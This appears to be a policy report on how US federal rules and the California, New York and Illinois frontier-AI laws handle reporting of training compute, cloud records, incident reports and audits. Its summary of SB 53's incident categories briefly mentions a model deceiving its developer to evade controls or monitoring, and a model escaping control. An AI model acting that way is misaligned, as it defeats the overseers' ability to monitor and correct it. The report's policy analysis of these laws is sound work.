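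The guidance interprets existing export rules, which are binding, and BIS has punished companies for ignoring warning signs. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip design software, admitted to 61 violations over exports to China. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" that one customer was an alias for a Chinese military university. The combined penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million. Cadence was not renting out computing power, but a cloud provider that ignored similar evidence would face the same standard.

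Another of the May documents lists 11 red flags and seven steps companies can take to keep advanced chips from reaching forbidden users. A seller might ask for a certificate describing the intended use, request a written statement from the data center, and check that the building can run the equipment. According to the National Law Review, this shifts much of the checking from cloud providers to the companies that sell them chips. A seller can find out a good deal about a data center at the time of the sale, but it has no obvious way of knowing who will rent the chips two years later.

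BIS has struggled to replace the Diffusion Rule. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau sent a new rule for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. The draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). In Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, an official asked about the withdrawal said that the rule had always been a draft.

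In mid-2026, Miller & Chevalier wrote that BIS had still not removed the Diffusion Rule from the Code of Federal Regulations, though it had chosen not to enforce it. The bureau planned to rescind the rule formally by the end of September 2026. Until it did, cloud providers still faced a written restriction on some of their foreign business, despite the public promise not to apply it.

One Biden rule from the same week, which BIS published on 16 January 2025, remained in force. It applies to companies that manufacture and package advanced chips, and it introduced a form for vetting their customers and required reports on some of the riskier ones. Officials can use these to find out who is ordering advanced chips, which helps them catch smugglers, but the reports come too early in the supply chain to include information about training runs.

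Members of Congress have tried to close the cloud gap by statute. The Remote Access Security Act would extend BIS's licensing power to foreign customers who use controlled chips over the internet. The House passed versions in September 2024 and January 2026, but the bill has no legal force unless the Senate also passes it and the president signs it. It would not create a general duty to report, so any records would depend on which customers BIS decided to restrict.

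### Voluntary disclosure by developers

In August 2024, while BIS was still preparing its quarterly reporting rule, NIST's AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their major models before and after release. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

The agreements are voluntary and produce different information from the reports BIS had wanted. Testers can measure how well a model finds software flaws or answers questions about biological weapons, but they cannot work out from its answers how many operations the developer used to train it. Because they need a model to test, they usually start near the end of development, whereas BIS had wanted notice up to six months before training began.

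Trump expanded this approach on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which directed agencies to work with leading developers on testing advanced models. A month later, Statement's *US Tightens Rules for Advanced AI Releases* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials and companies were close to agreeing on voluntary release standards. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use the models in the United States and abroad.

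The White House said on 1 August that it had finished a voluntary framework for disclosure and review before release, but it did not publish the framework or name the companies that had agreed to take part. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), which the nonprofit sent to BIS and the White House science office six days later, asked for the full text, the list of participants and the legal authority. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group with very different politics, had made a similar request about the DPA in 2023.

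Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether companies disclose their training compute or the location of their chips. "Disclosure" could mean a detailed account of the training run or just early access to the finished model. Even a detailed account would come from the developer alone, and officials have said nothing about the framework to suggest that cloud companies would supply records to check it against.

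The June order also led to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities that the White House launched on 14 July with the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. It is also voluntary and, according to Protect Democracy, has no new statutory authority. It might show officials what AI systems can do to other people's software, but they would learn about the systems' training only indirectly.

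The government's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI raise the question of how voluntary these measures are. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend worldwide access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Protect Democracy, citing a complaint in a lawsuit against the government, says that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Commerce later let unnamed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. OpenAI agreed in informal negotiations to limit its forthcoming models to partners that the government had vetted.

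A developer that has watched this happen to a competitor has a strong reason to join a voluntary framework, but that pressure is not a legal duty to answer fully. The DPA penalizes willfully withholding an answer, while no known penalty applies to giving an incomplete account of a training run under the 2026 framework.

Commerce's June 2026 export order to Anthropic was far more intrusive than anything in section 4.2 of Biden's order. Biden had asked companies for information and left them free to release their models, while Commerce stopped a release. Commerce did so without any routine system for finding out how the models had been trained. The export order was binding while it lasted, but it controlled who could use two finished models, and nothing in the public account suggests that it required Anthropic to report its training compute.

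### Bills for mandatory reports

Some members of Congress wanted to make developer reports compulsory again, with a firmer legal basis. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft of a broad AI law that would require developers to report critical safety incidents to Commerce. Representative Nathaniel Moran then put a reporting requirement in a separate bill, which he thought would attract more bipartisan support and move faster, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

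The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) covers several dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covers evidence that a model has shown, without prompting, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. This information is arguably more useful to the government than a count of computing operations. But unlike the compute threshold in Biden's order, this reporting would depend on testing, because a company would have to notice a capability before it could report it. A developer that tested its models less would have less to report.

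In July Obernolte followed with a broader bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. He had objected to Gina Raimondo in 2024 that Congress never meant the DPA for this purpose, and a new law would resolve that objection.

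## California: the cloud duty in SB 1047 and its absence from SB 53

In August 2024, while Commerce's cloud proposal was still pending, the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made cloud companies keep records on their large customers, American as well as foreign. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which puts disclosure duties on AI developers but none on cloud companies. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

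The vetoed bill, SB 1047, mostly regulated developers. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. An outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year from 2026.

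Section 22604 of SB 1047 covered anyone who operated a computing cluster. The bill's definition of a cluster closely followed the one in Biden's 2023 executive order but omitted the requirement that all the machines be in one data center.

### What SB 1047 required of cluster operators

The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model". The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined this as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million at market prices. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. An operator might not have known whether a customer was training a new model or fine-tuning an existing one, and therefore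 which thresholds applied.

For these customers, the operator needed written procedures to:

- obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details, email address and telephone number;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- check the customer's details and repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale;
- keep the IP addresses from which the customer used or managed the service, with dates and times;
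- keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request;
- promptly shut down, if necessary, any computers the customer was using to train or run models.

Most of the list resembles Commerce's cloud proposal, but section 22604 had no nationality test, so an operator would have had to ask a company in San Francisco the same questions as one in Singapore. Heim and colleagues had wanted the federal government to close this gap by covering US customers too.

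The section also differed from the federal proposals by requiring operators to report only if the attorney general asked. Officials would not have learned about a training run when it began, and they would have needed some reason to suspect a developer before the records became useful.

In the earlier example, a developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations on a cluster of 120,000 H100s but claims to have used 8 × 10^25, and the owner's report to BIS would not have exposed the false claim. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked the operator why the developer wanted the chips and whether the operator had concluded that the developer was training a covered model. A written "yes" to the second question would have been good evidence against the developer's claim.

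Section 22604 did not list chip counts or hours of use among the records operators would have had to keep, so the attorney general would probably still have needed the invoices. Operators would almost certainly have had to work out those figures, though, to decide whether a customer had enough capacity to train a covered model.

### Customers and clusters outside the duty

SB 1047 would have missed some of the same training runs as the federal proposals. The operator of the 16,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would have had no duties, because the cluster's peak was far below 10^20 operations per second. Google would have had no customer to question when it trained on its own hardware. Government agencies that operated clusters were also outside the bill's definition of a "person".

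The section gave no time period for measuring a customer's use, which would have caused trouble for long contracts. A customer renting 5,000 H100s in a much larger cluster needs about 19 months, at 40% utilization, to perform 10^26 operations. It is unclear whether the operator should have questioned this customer on the first day or only as the total approached the threshold. It is also unclear what "assess" required. A customer can use the same chips to train a new model or to run a finished one for millions of users. The operator would have had to ask which the customer intended, and the bill did not explain how far the operator could trust the answer.

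The fines were small. An operator would have faced up to $50,000 for a first violation, up to $100,000 for later ones, and at most $10 million for a set of related violations. The maximum first fine would have been about 0.04% of a $139 million contract, the approximate price of 10^26 operations at $2 per chip-hour. Commerce's proposal had allowed fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction, which a large cloud company would probably have taken more seriously than the fines.

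### Objections to the cloud duty

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that works on technology, raised the privacy problem in a March 2024 letter about an earlier version of the bill. EFF (2024) complained that the bill did not make clear how the attorney general, a planned state agency or the police could demand customers' information or the shutdown of a model. It feared "troublesome government control" over models that people were using lawfully.

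Legislators addressed some of these objections. They dropped the planned agency, so only the attorney general would have had the right to request the records, and they let operators collect a company's general contact details instead of a named employee's. But the final text set no standard for when the attorney general could request records. It also exempted developers' safety protocols and audit reports from public-records requests, but not operators' records, although the state's general exemptions might have protected those.

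EFF's objection to the shutdown requirement was stronger. Operators had to be able to cut off a customer's finished products as well as its training, but section 22604 did not specify when they should. The attorney general would normally have needed a court order to force a shutdown, but an operator worried about its own liability might have cut off a customer without one.

In its letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wanted the whole section removed because it duplicated "existing federal requirements", which the letter did not name, and fell outside the scope of developer safety. Commerce had proposed federal identity checks six months earlier, but the proposal was not binding, and even a final rule would have applied the checks only to foreign customers' accounts. The duplication argument was therefore wrong about most of the duty. Anthropic was right about scope, since cloud companies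 are not developers, but this did not show that their records were useless for checking developers.

Legislators appear to have kept the duty deliberately. In June the bill also required cluster operators to publish uniform prices, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Anthropic asked for the removal of both cloud provisions, the customer checks in section 22604 and the price rule in section 22605. The final bill includes section 22604 but has no section 22605, so legislators dropped only the price rule.

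By August, Anthropic no longer treated the checks as a serious obstacle. It wrote to Newsom that legislators had not addressed its concern about them, but that the burden was "likely to be manageable" if officials used their powers sensibly (Anthropic, 2024). It thought the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

Business groups were much more hostile. The California Chamber of Commerce had led a coalition against the bill since the spring, when it called the requirements for cluster operators "questionable" (CalChamber, 2024). On 6 September it asked for a veto on behalf of 14 organizations, including CCIA and the National Venture Capital Association. It argued that operators would have to predict their customers' intentions, that the checks violated customers' privacy and security, and that customers might leave American cloud providers as a result (CalChamber, 2024).

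The letter quotes older wording from the bill about whether a customer intends to "deploy" a covered model. By then the text referred to training one. The older wording made the duty look broader than it was, because many more companies deploy large models than train them.

The prediction that customers would leave is also doubtful for contracts of this size. A company that spends over $100 million on computing has already given its supplier its name, payment details and a contact. It would also have had few foreign clusters to choose from. If such a company had moved abroad, the more likely reason would have been fear that an operator might shut down its products or that details of an unreleased model would reach the attorney general.

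### The veto message

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) mentioned cloud companies once, when he described the bill as covering developers and "those providing the computing power". He did not object to the cloud companies' duties or mention customer checks.

Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, and regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

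That reasoning would also count against the cloud duty, which depended on the same threshold, but Newsom did not make the connection. It also fits poorly with SB 53, which he signed a year later and which again used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

### How SB 53 came to leave out the cloud

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to propose a better approach. Its final report, published in June 2025, drew on empirical research, historical case studies and modeling, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025).

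Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, before the working group had published its report, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee described an early version that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. No opponents wrote to the committee in time for its hearing. The version of 8 July, a few weeks after the report, added requirements for published safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports, all of which applied to developers.

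After the report appeared, Wiener brought back much of what SB 1047 required of developers in a lighter form, but left out the duty on cloud companies. He is not known to have explained why. The findings at the start of SB 53 cover the benefits of transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection, with no mention of cloud companies. In its July analysis, the Assembly committee described SB 1047's safety protocols, audits and proposed state board, but not its duty on cluster operators.

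Legislators also did not bargain the cloud duty away before SB 53 passed. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) listed 13 ways they had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Removing a cloud duty is not on the list, presumably because SB 53 never contained one.

Lobbying over SB 1047 is one plausible reason SB 53 has no cloud duty. In February 2025, months after the veto, CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still called SB 1047's customer checks "industry-killing." Anthropic, which had asked for the checks to be removed, supported SB 53. The working group's report may also have led Wiener to favor disclosure by developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 adopts key elements of the report. A complete change of backers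 doesn't explain the omission, because Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills.

Wiener may have left the duty out to win over business groups, but CalChamber, CCIA and the trade association TechNet still opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

### Which developers SB 53 covers

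The final amendments of 5 September 2025 created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026.

The act covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much computing power.

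Unlike the BIS proposal, SB 53 clearly specifies how to count fine-tuning. The total includes the operations used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) or other material changes the developer makes. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

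The rule is harder to apply when one company adapts another's model. Suppose a startup downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with a tiny fraction of that amount. The modified model is above the threshold if the original training run counts. But the act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests the startup is not responsible for operations somebody else performed.

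SB 53 dropped SB 1047's $100 million cost test. At the H100 speeds used in the earlier examples, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $97 million at $1.40 an hour. A model trained at that cost would have fallen outside SB 1047 but would be a frontier model under SB 53. SB 53 will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, unless legislators raise the threshold.

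To spare smaller companies, the act applies most of its duties only to "large" frontier developers, those whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A small laboratory therefore counts as "large" if a large corporation owns it, while an independent laboratory that sells nothing does not, even if it has raised billions from investors. Legislators started with no revenue test and considered a $100 million threshold before settling on $500 million.

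### What developers must publish and report

| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework | No | Yes | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report | Basic facts about the model | Basic facts, plus summaries of risk assessments | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
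| Send the state summaries of any risk assessments of internal use | No | Yes | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

In the framework, a developer explains how it assesses and reduces "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

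A framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's danger thresholds, its use of outside testers, the security of its unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The act does not set the thresholds or require any particular safeguard. But a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so an ambitious promise exposes it to more liability than a vague one.

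The basic transparency report gives only the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, describe how far third parties were involved, and list other steps they took under their frameworks. A developer can include all of this in the longer technical document, or "system card", that many companies already publish with a new model.

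In both kinds of document, the developer may leave out trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to explain what kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see a developer's full safety protocol and audit report on request, but SB 53 has no such provision.

Developers send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency. These summaries matter because a transparency report is due only when a developer releases a model to others, and a company can use a powerful model for months before the public has access to it.

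OES also receives the incident reports. The urgent 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
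- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The first of these covers the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it causes injury. If spies copied the weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and the July version of SB 53 covered any unauthorized access to weights. Legislators added the injury requirement because opponents had objected to the category's breadth. For a state that wants early warning, the theft itself would have been a much better trigger, since the injury might come years later or in another country.

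OES can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard instead, if it finds the standard at least as strict. A law like the one Representative Moran proposed might qualify.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the signed text, including the sections on employees and penalties. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

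If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, for instance, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from these protections in September. An engineer who schedules training runs probably knows a model's training compute better than anyone on the safety team, but may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer.

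Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish or send a required document, make a prohibited false statement, fail to report an incident, or violate their own frameworks. The committee had earlier considered a maximum of $10 million. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties.

SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but they face no civil penalty for violating any part of the act. A covered employee can still sue them for retaliation.

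### When a developer claims to be below the threshold

SB 53 does not require any developer to state its training compute. The law does not include the figure in the required contents of transparency reports, frameworks or incident reports. A developer that publishes a framework implies that at least one of its models used more than 10^26 operations, but it need not disclose whether the total was slightly above that or 50 times higher.

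Developers below the threshold do not have to file anything, so a developer above it could pass as one of them by staying silent, without making a false claim. The act creates no register of frontier developers. They publish their frameworks on their own websites and do not have to send copies to the state.

The ban on false statements would not help much either. It covers statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk, and a large developer's compliance with its framework. A false figure for training compute does not clearly fall under any of these. If a large developer lied about its training compute, the attorney general would more likely sue it for failing to publish the required documents.

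Officials would first have to find out, which might happen if an employee told them or if outside researchers estimated the model's training compute from public information. The attorney general could then presumably subpoena the cloud company's invoices. Under SB 1047, a cloud company with a large enough cluster would have had to keep seven years of records ready for such a request. SB 53 has no such requirement, so the state would have to rely on whatever records the company had kept for its own business.

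Some false claims would be much easier to detect from invoices than others. The developer that used 2 × 10^26 operations but claimed 8 × 10^25 would have paid for about 139 million chip-hours. Its claim could be true only if the chips had run at about 16% utilization, which is implausibly low for a well-managed training run.

A developer might use 1.1 × 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning, but admit only to the 9 × 10^25 in its original run. At 40% utilization, its invoices would show about 76 million chip-hours. The same chip-hours would be consistent with the lower figure at 33% utilization, close to the 34% that Heim and colleagues assumed. The attorney general could not prove the case without performance data from the chips or the developer's own training logs.

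This second kind of false claim may be more tempting under SB 53, because a company just above 10^26 operations could avoid the act by omitting a small part of its total. A company far above the threshold gains nothing by slightly understating its total, since the act has no further tiers.

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must consider whether parties "other than the frontier developer" can verify who is covered, but it can only advise the legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power in September 2025.

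### The record since January 2026

SB 53's disclosure rules make it hard for outsiders to judge how well the act is working. Outsiders can read frameworks and transparency reports on developers' websites, but the incident reports and the summaries of internal risks are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. It is therefore unclear how many incidents, if any, developers have reported to OES.

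By October 2026, a large developer that followed the default schedule and kept assessing the risks of internal use should have sent OES about three summaries. The public cannot check whether OES received them or what it did with them.

OES and the attorney general are due to publish their first official figures on 1 January 2027. OES will cover the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general will cover whistleblower reports, both in combined, anonymous form. Neither publication may include details that would reveal trade secrets or compromise security. If OES has reviewed only one or two incidents, it may struggle to say anything useful without identifying the company.

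Enforcement is easier to observe once it reaches a court, because the attorney general has to sue to collect a penalty. An investigation can stay secret for much longer. A first year without penalties would be weak evidence that every developer had complied, particularly since the state has no list of the companies that have to comply.

### Is disclosure by developers enough?

Only developers can provide most of the information SB 53 requires. A cloud company can count chips, but it does not know how its customer tests whether models could help with biological weapons or what the customer would do about an alarming result. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic argued that publishing safety plans would create accountability and encourage companies to compete on safety. It also warned that burdensome rules could turn people against any regulation of catastrophic risks, so a good law should impose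 no unnecessary burden.

The leading developers also have little reason to hide that the act covers them. According to its findings, the major companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A company that advertises one of the world's most capable models would find it awkward to claim it had used less computing power than a 2025 model such as Grok 3. For these companies, a cloud provider's records would mostly confirm what everybody already assumes about how much computing power they use.

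Relying only on developers to disclose works less well for a company that nobody is watching. A new laboratory could rent enough chips for a frontier model, decide privately that it was below the threshold, and publish nothing. If its revenue was under $500 million, the state could not fine it even after discovering that it had crossed the threshold. The act's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but its provisions let each developer decide whether it is covered and what to measure in its framework.

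Another weakness of SB 53 is that a developer does not have to tell California it has started a training run. Officials may first hear about a model through a summary of its internal use, or when the developer releases it. BIS had wanted up to six months' notice, and even the federal cloud proposal would have required a report within 15 days of a foreign customer's contract. SB 1047 would not have fixed the late notice, because it would have required cloud operators to keep records but not to report them.

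There is little evidence that the cloud duty had to be dropped for SB 53 to become law. SB 1047 reached Newsom's desk with the duty in it, his veto message did not object to the duty, and Anthropic thought it manageable. The bill's liability rules and its restrictions on releasing models drew far more opposition.

Legislators could have added a much smaller duty to SB 53 by requiring cloud companies to keep records of chip types, chip counts and hours for any customer whose use could exceed 10^26 operations, whatever the size of the cluster. Companies would have had to provide these records when the attorney general had grounds to doubt a developer's account. They would not have had to guess a customer's intentions or prepare to shut down its products, the parts of SB 1047 that critics had most reason to dislike. The duty would not have caught a developer just above the threshold, but it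 would have made a large false claim much riskier.

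## New York and Illinois: developer disclosure, registration and audits

New York and Illinois have passed laws closely modeled on California's SB 53 that take effect on 1 January 2027. They use California's threshold of 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Unlike California, both states will keep a register of these large developers. Illinois will also require them to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither state requires cloud companies to report on their customers.

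### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

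The amendments replaced almost the whole act. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes an earlier version, which applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also covered some smaller models that a developer had "distilled" from a frontier model by transferring the larger model's abilities to them. Mondaq lists an annual independent audit and state officials' access to unredacted safety protocols among the requirements. None of this is in the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

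The act now applies to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, wherever the developer has its headquarters. It exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state. Large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports with much the same contents as California's. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Under state guidance, these summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

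New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so putting off a formal conclusion does not delay the deadline. Like California, New York also requires a warning within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that this warning does not replace the 72-hour report to the state.

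The definition of an incident is the same as California's, however, so New York will hear sooner about the same narrow set of events.

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, will run the system, and large developers will pay its costs. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, in September 2026. Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

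### What developers must tell the register

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement must include:

- the developer's name and any other names it does business under;
- the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices;
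- its main owners;
- three people the state can contact.

The list does not include the developer's training compute or the name of its cloud provider. DIGIT can ask for both without a new law, because the act requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". It is unclear whether the portal's form asks for either.

In both New York and California, a false figure for training compute doesn't clearly break the law. Adding those two questions would fix this in New York, where a developer that gives false information in its statement faces a penalty of $1,000 for each day it fails to correct it, after notice and a hearing. That penalty, about $365,000 a year, is trivial for a company of this size, but the attorney general might also argue that a false statement is not a "compliant document" and seek up to $1 million. With the provider's name, the attorney general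 would also know whose invoices to request.

A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, so the ownership list would show DIGIT whether a cloud company had a stake that large. This would be useful to know because Heim and colleagues worried that cloud providers with financial ties to a developer might collude with it. But a cloud company that invests in a developer doesn't necessarily supply its computing, and a publicly traded developer has to list only owners of 50% or more.

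DIGIT must publish the names of the developers that have filed. A journalist or competitor can ask why a well-known company is missing, but the list won't show whether the company has too little revenue, has no model above the threshold, or is breaking the law. Smaller frontier developers do not have to register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that failed to register.

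On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched a research center at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. She had announced it in January with $55 million in donations and capital. The center could give the state independent information about how a model behaves, but not about its training compute.

### Who audits developers in Illinois

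Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to impose such duties on large AI developers and the first to require annual independent audits. Another law firm's summary, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), presents the audits as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

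The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires registration and 72-hour incident reports from 1 January 2027 and audits from 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The duty to publish a safety framework begins the same day as the audits, so the first auditors may have only a short record of compliance to examine.

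The developer chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but as in financial audits, an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The act does not limit how many years the same firm can do the job, and it sets no penalty for an auditor that does the job badly.

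Illinois requires audits of developers, but it does not require auditors to have state approval or appear on any list. California enacted a law on an auditor registry in September 2026. A registry could help developers and the public judge who is qualified, but California's SB 53 does not require a developer to hire an auditor.

The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10 of the act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. Section 15 covers incident reports, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident on time. The audit report must also assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material deviations, the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed.

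Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act. If officials ask for the full report, the developer can still redact it to protect trade secrets and security, even though these officials enforce the act. But the act also exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public-records disclosure, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some another way, perhaps by subpoena.

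### Whether the auditor can see cloud bills

Illinois gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The text does not mention cloud bills, usage logs or training compute.

An auditor would still have a good argument for seeing training logs and cloud invoices. Suppose a large developer publishes a transparency report for one model but treats a second model as below the threshold. To decide whether the second model also needed a report, the auditor needs to know how much computing went into it, and the logs and invoices are the obvious evidence. Without them, the auditor would be relying on the developer to decide which of its models the law covers.

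The developer might reply that the audit covers its safety practices, not its accounts. The act has no procedure for settling such a dispute. The auditor has some leverage because it must describe what it reviewed, and a reader could see that invoices were missing unless the developer had redacted that description. The developer can also make the auditor work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions are reasonable for model weights, but they would make it tedious to compare months of logs with invoices.

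Even with full access, the auditor would normally get the invoices from the developer. A financial auditor can reduce the risk of forged or missing documents by writing to a client's bank to confirm a balance. Illinois audits must be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", so an AI auditor might reasonably ask a cloud company to confirm a customer's chip-hours in the same way. The act would not require the company to answer.

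### What an auditor and a cloud provider could each catch

An auditor sees far more of a developer's work than a cloud provider does, but an audit happens only if the developer accepts that the law applies. In the earlier example, a developer used 2 × 10^26 operations and claimed 8 × 10^25. If it already had another model above the threshold and enough revenue, Illinois would require an audit, and an auditor who checked the invoices could expose the false claim.

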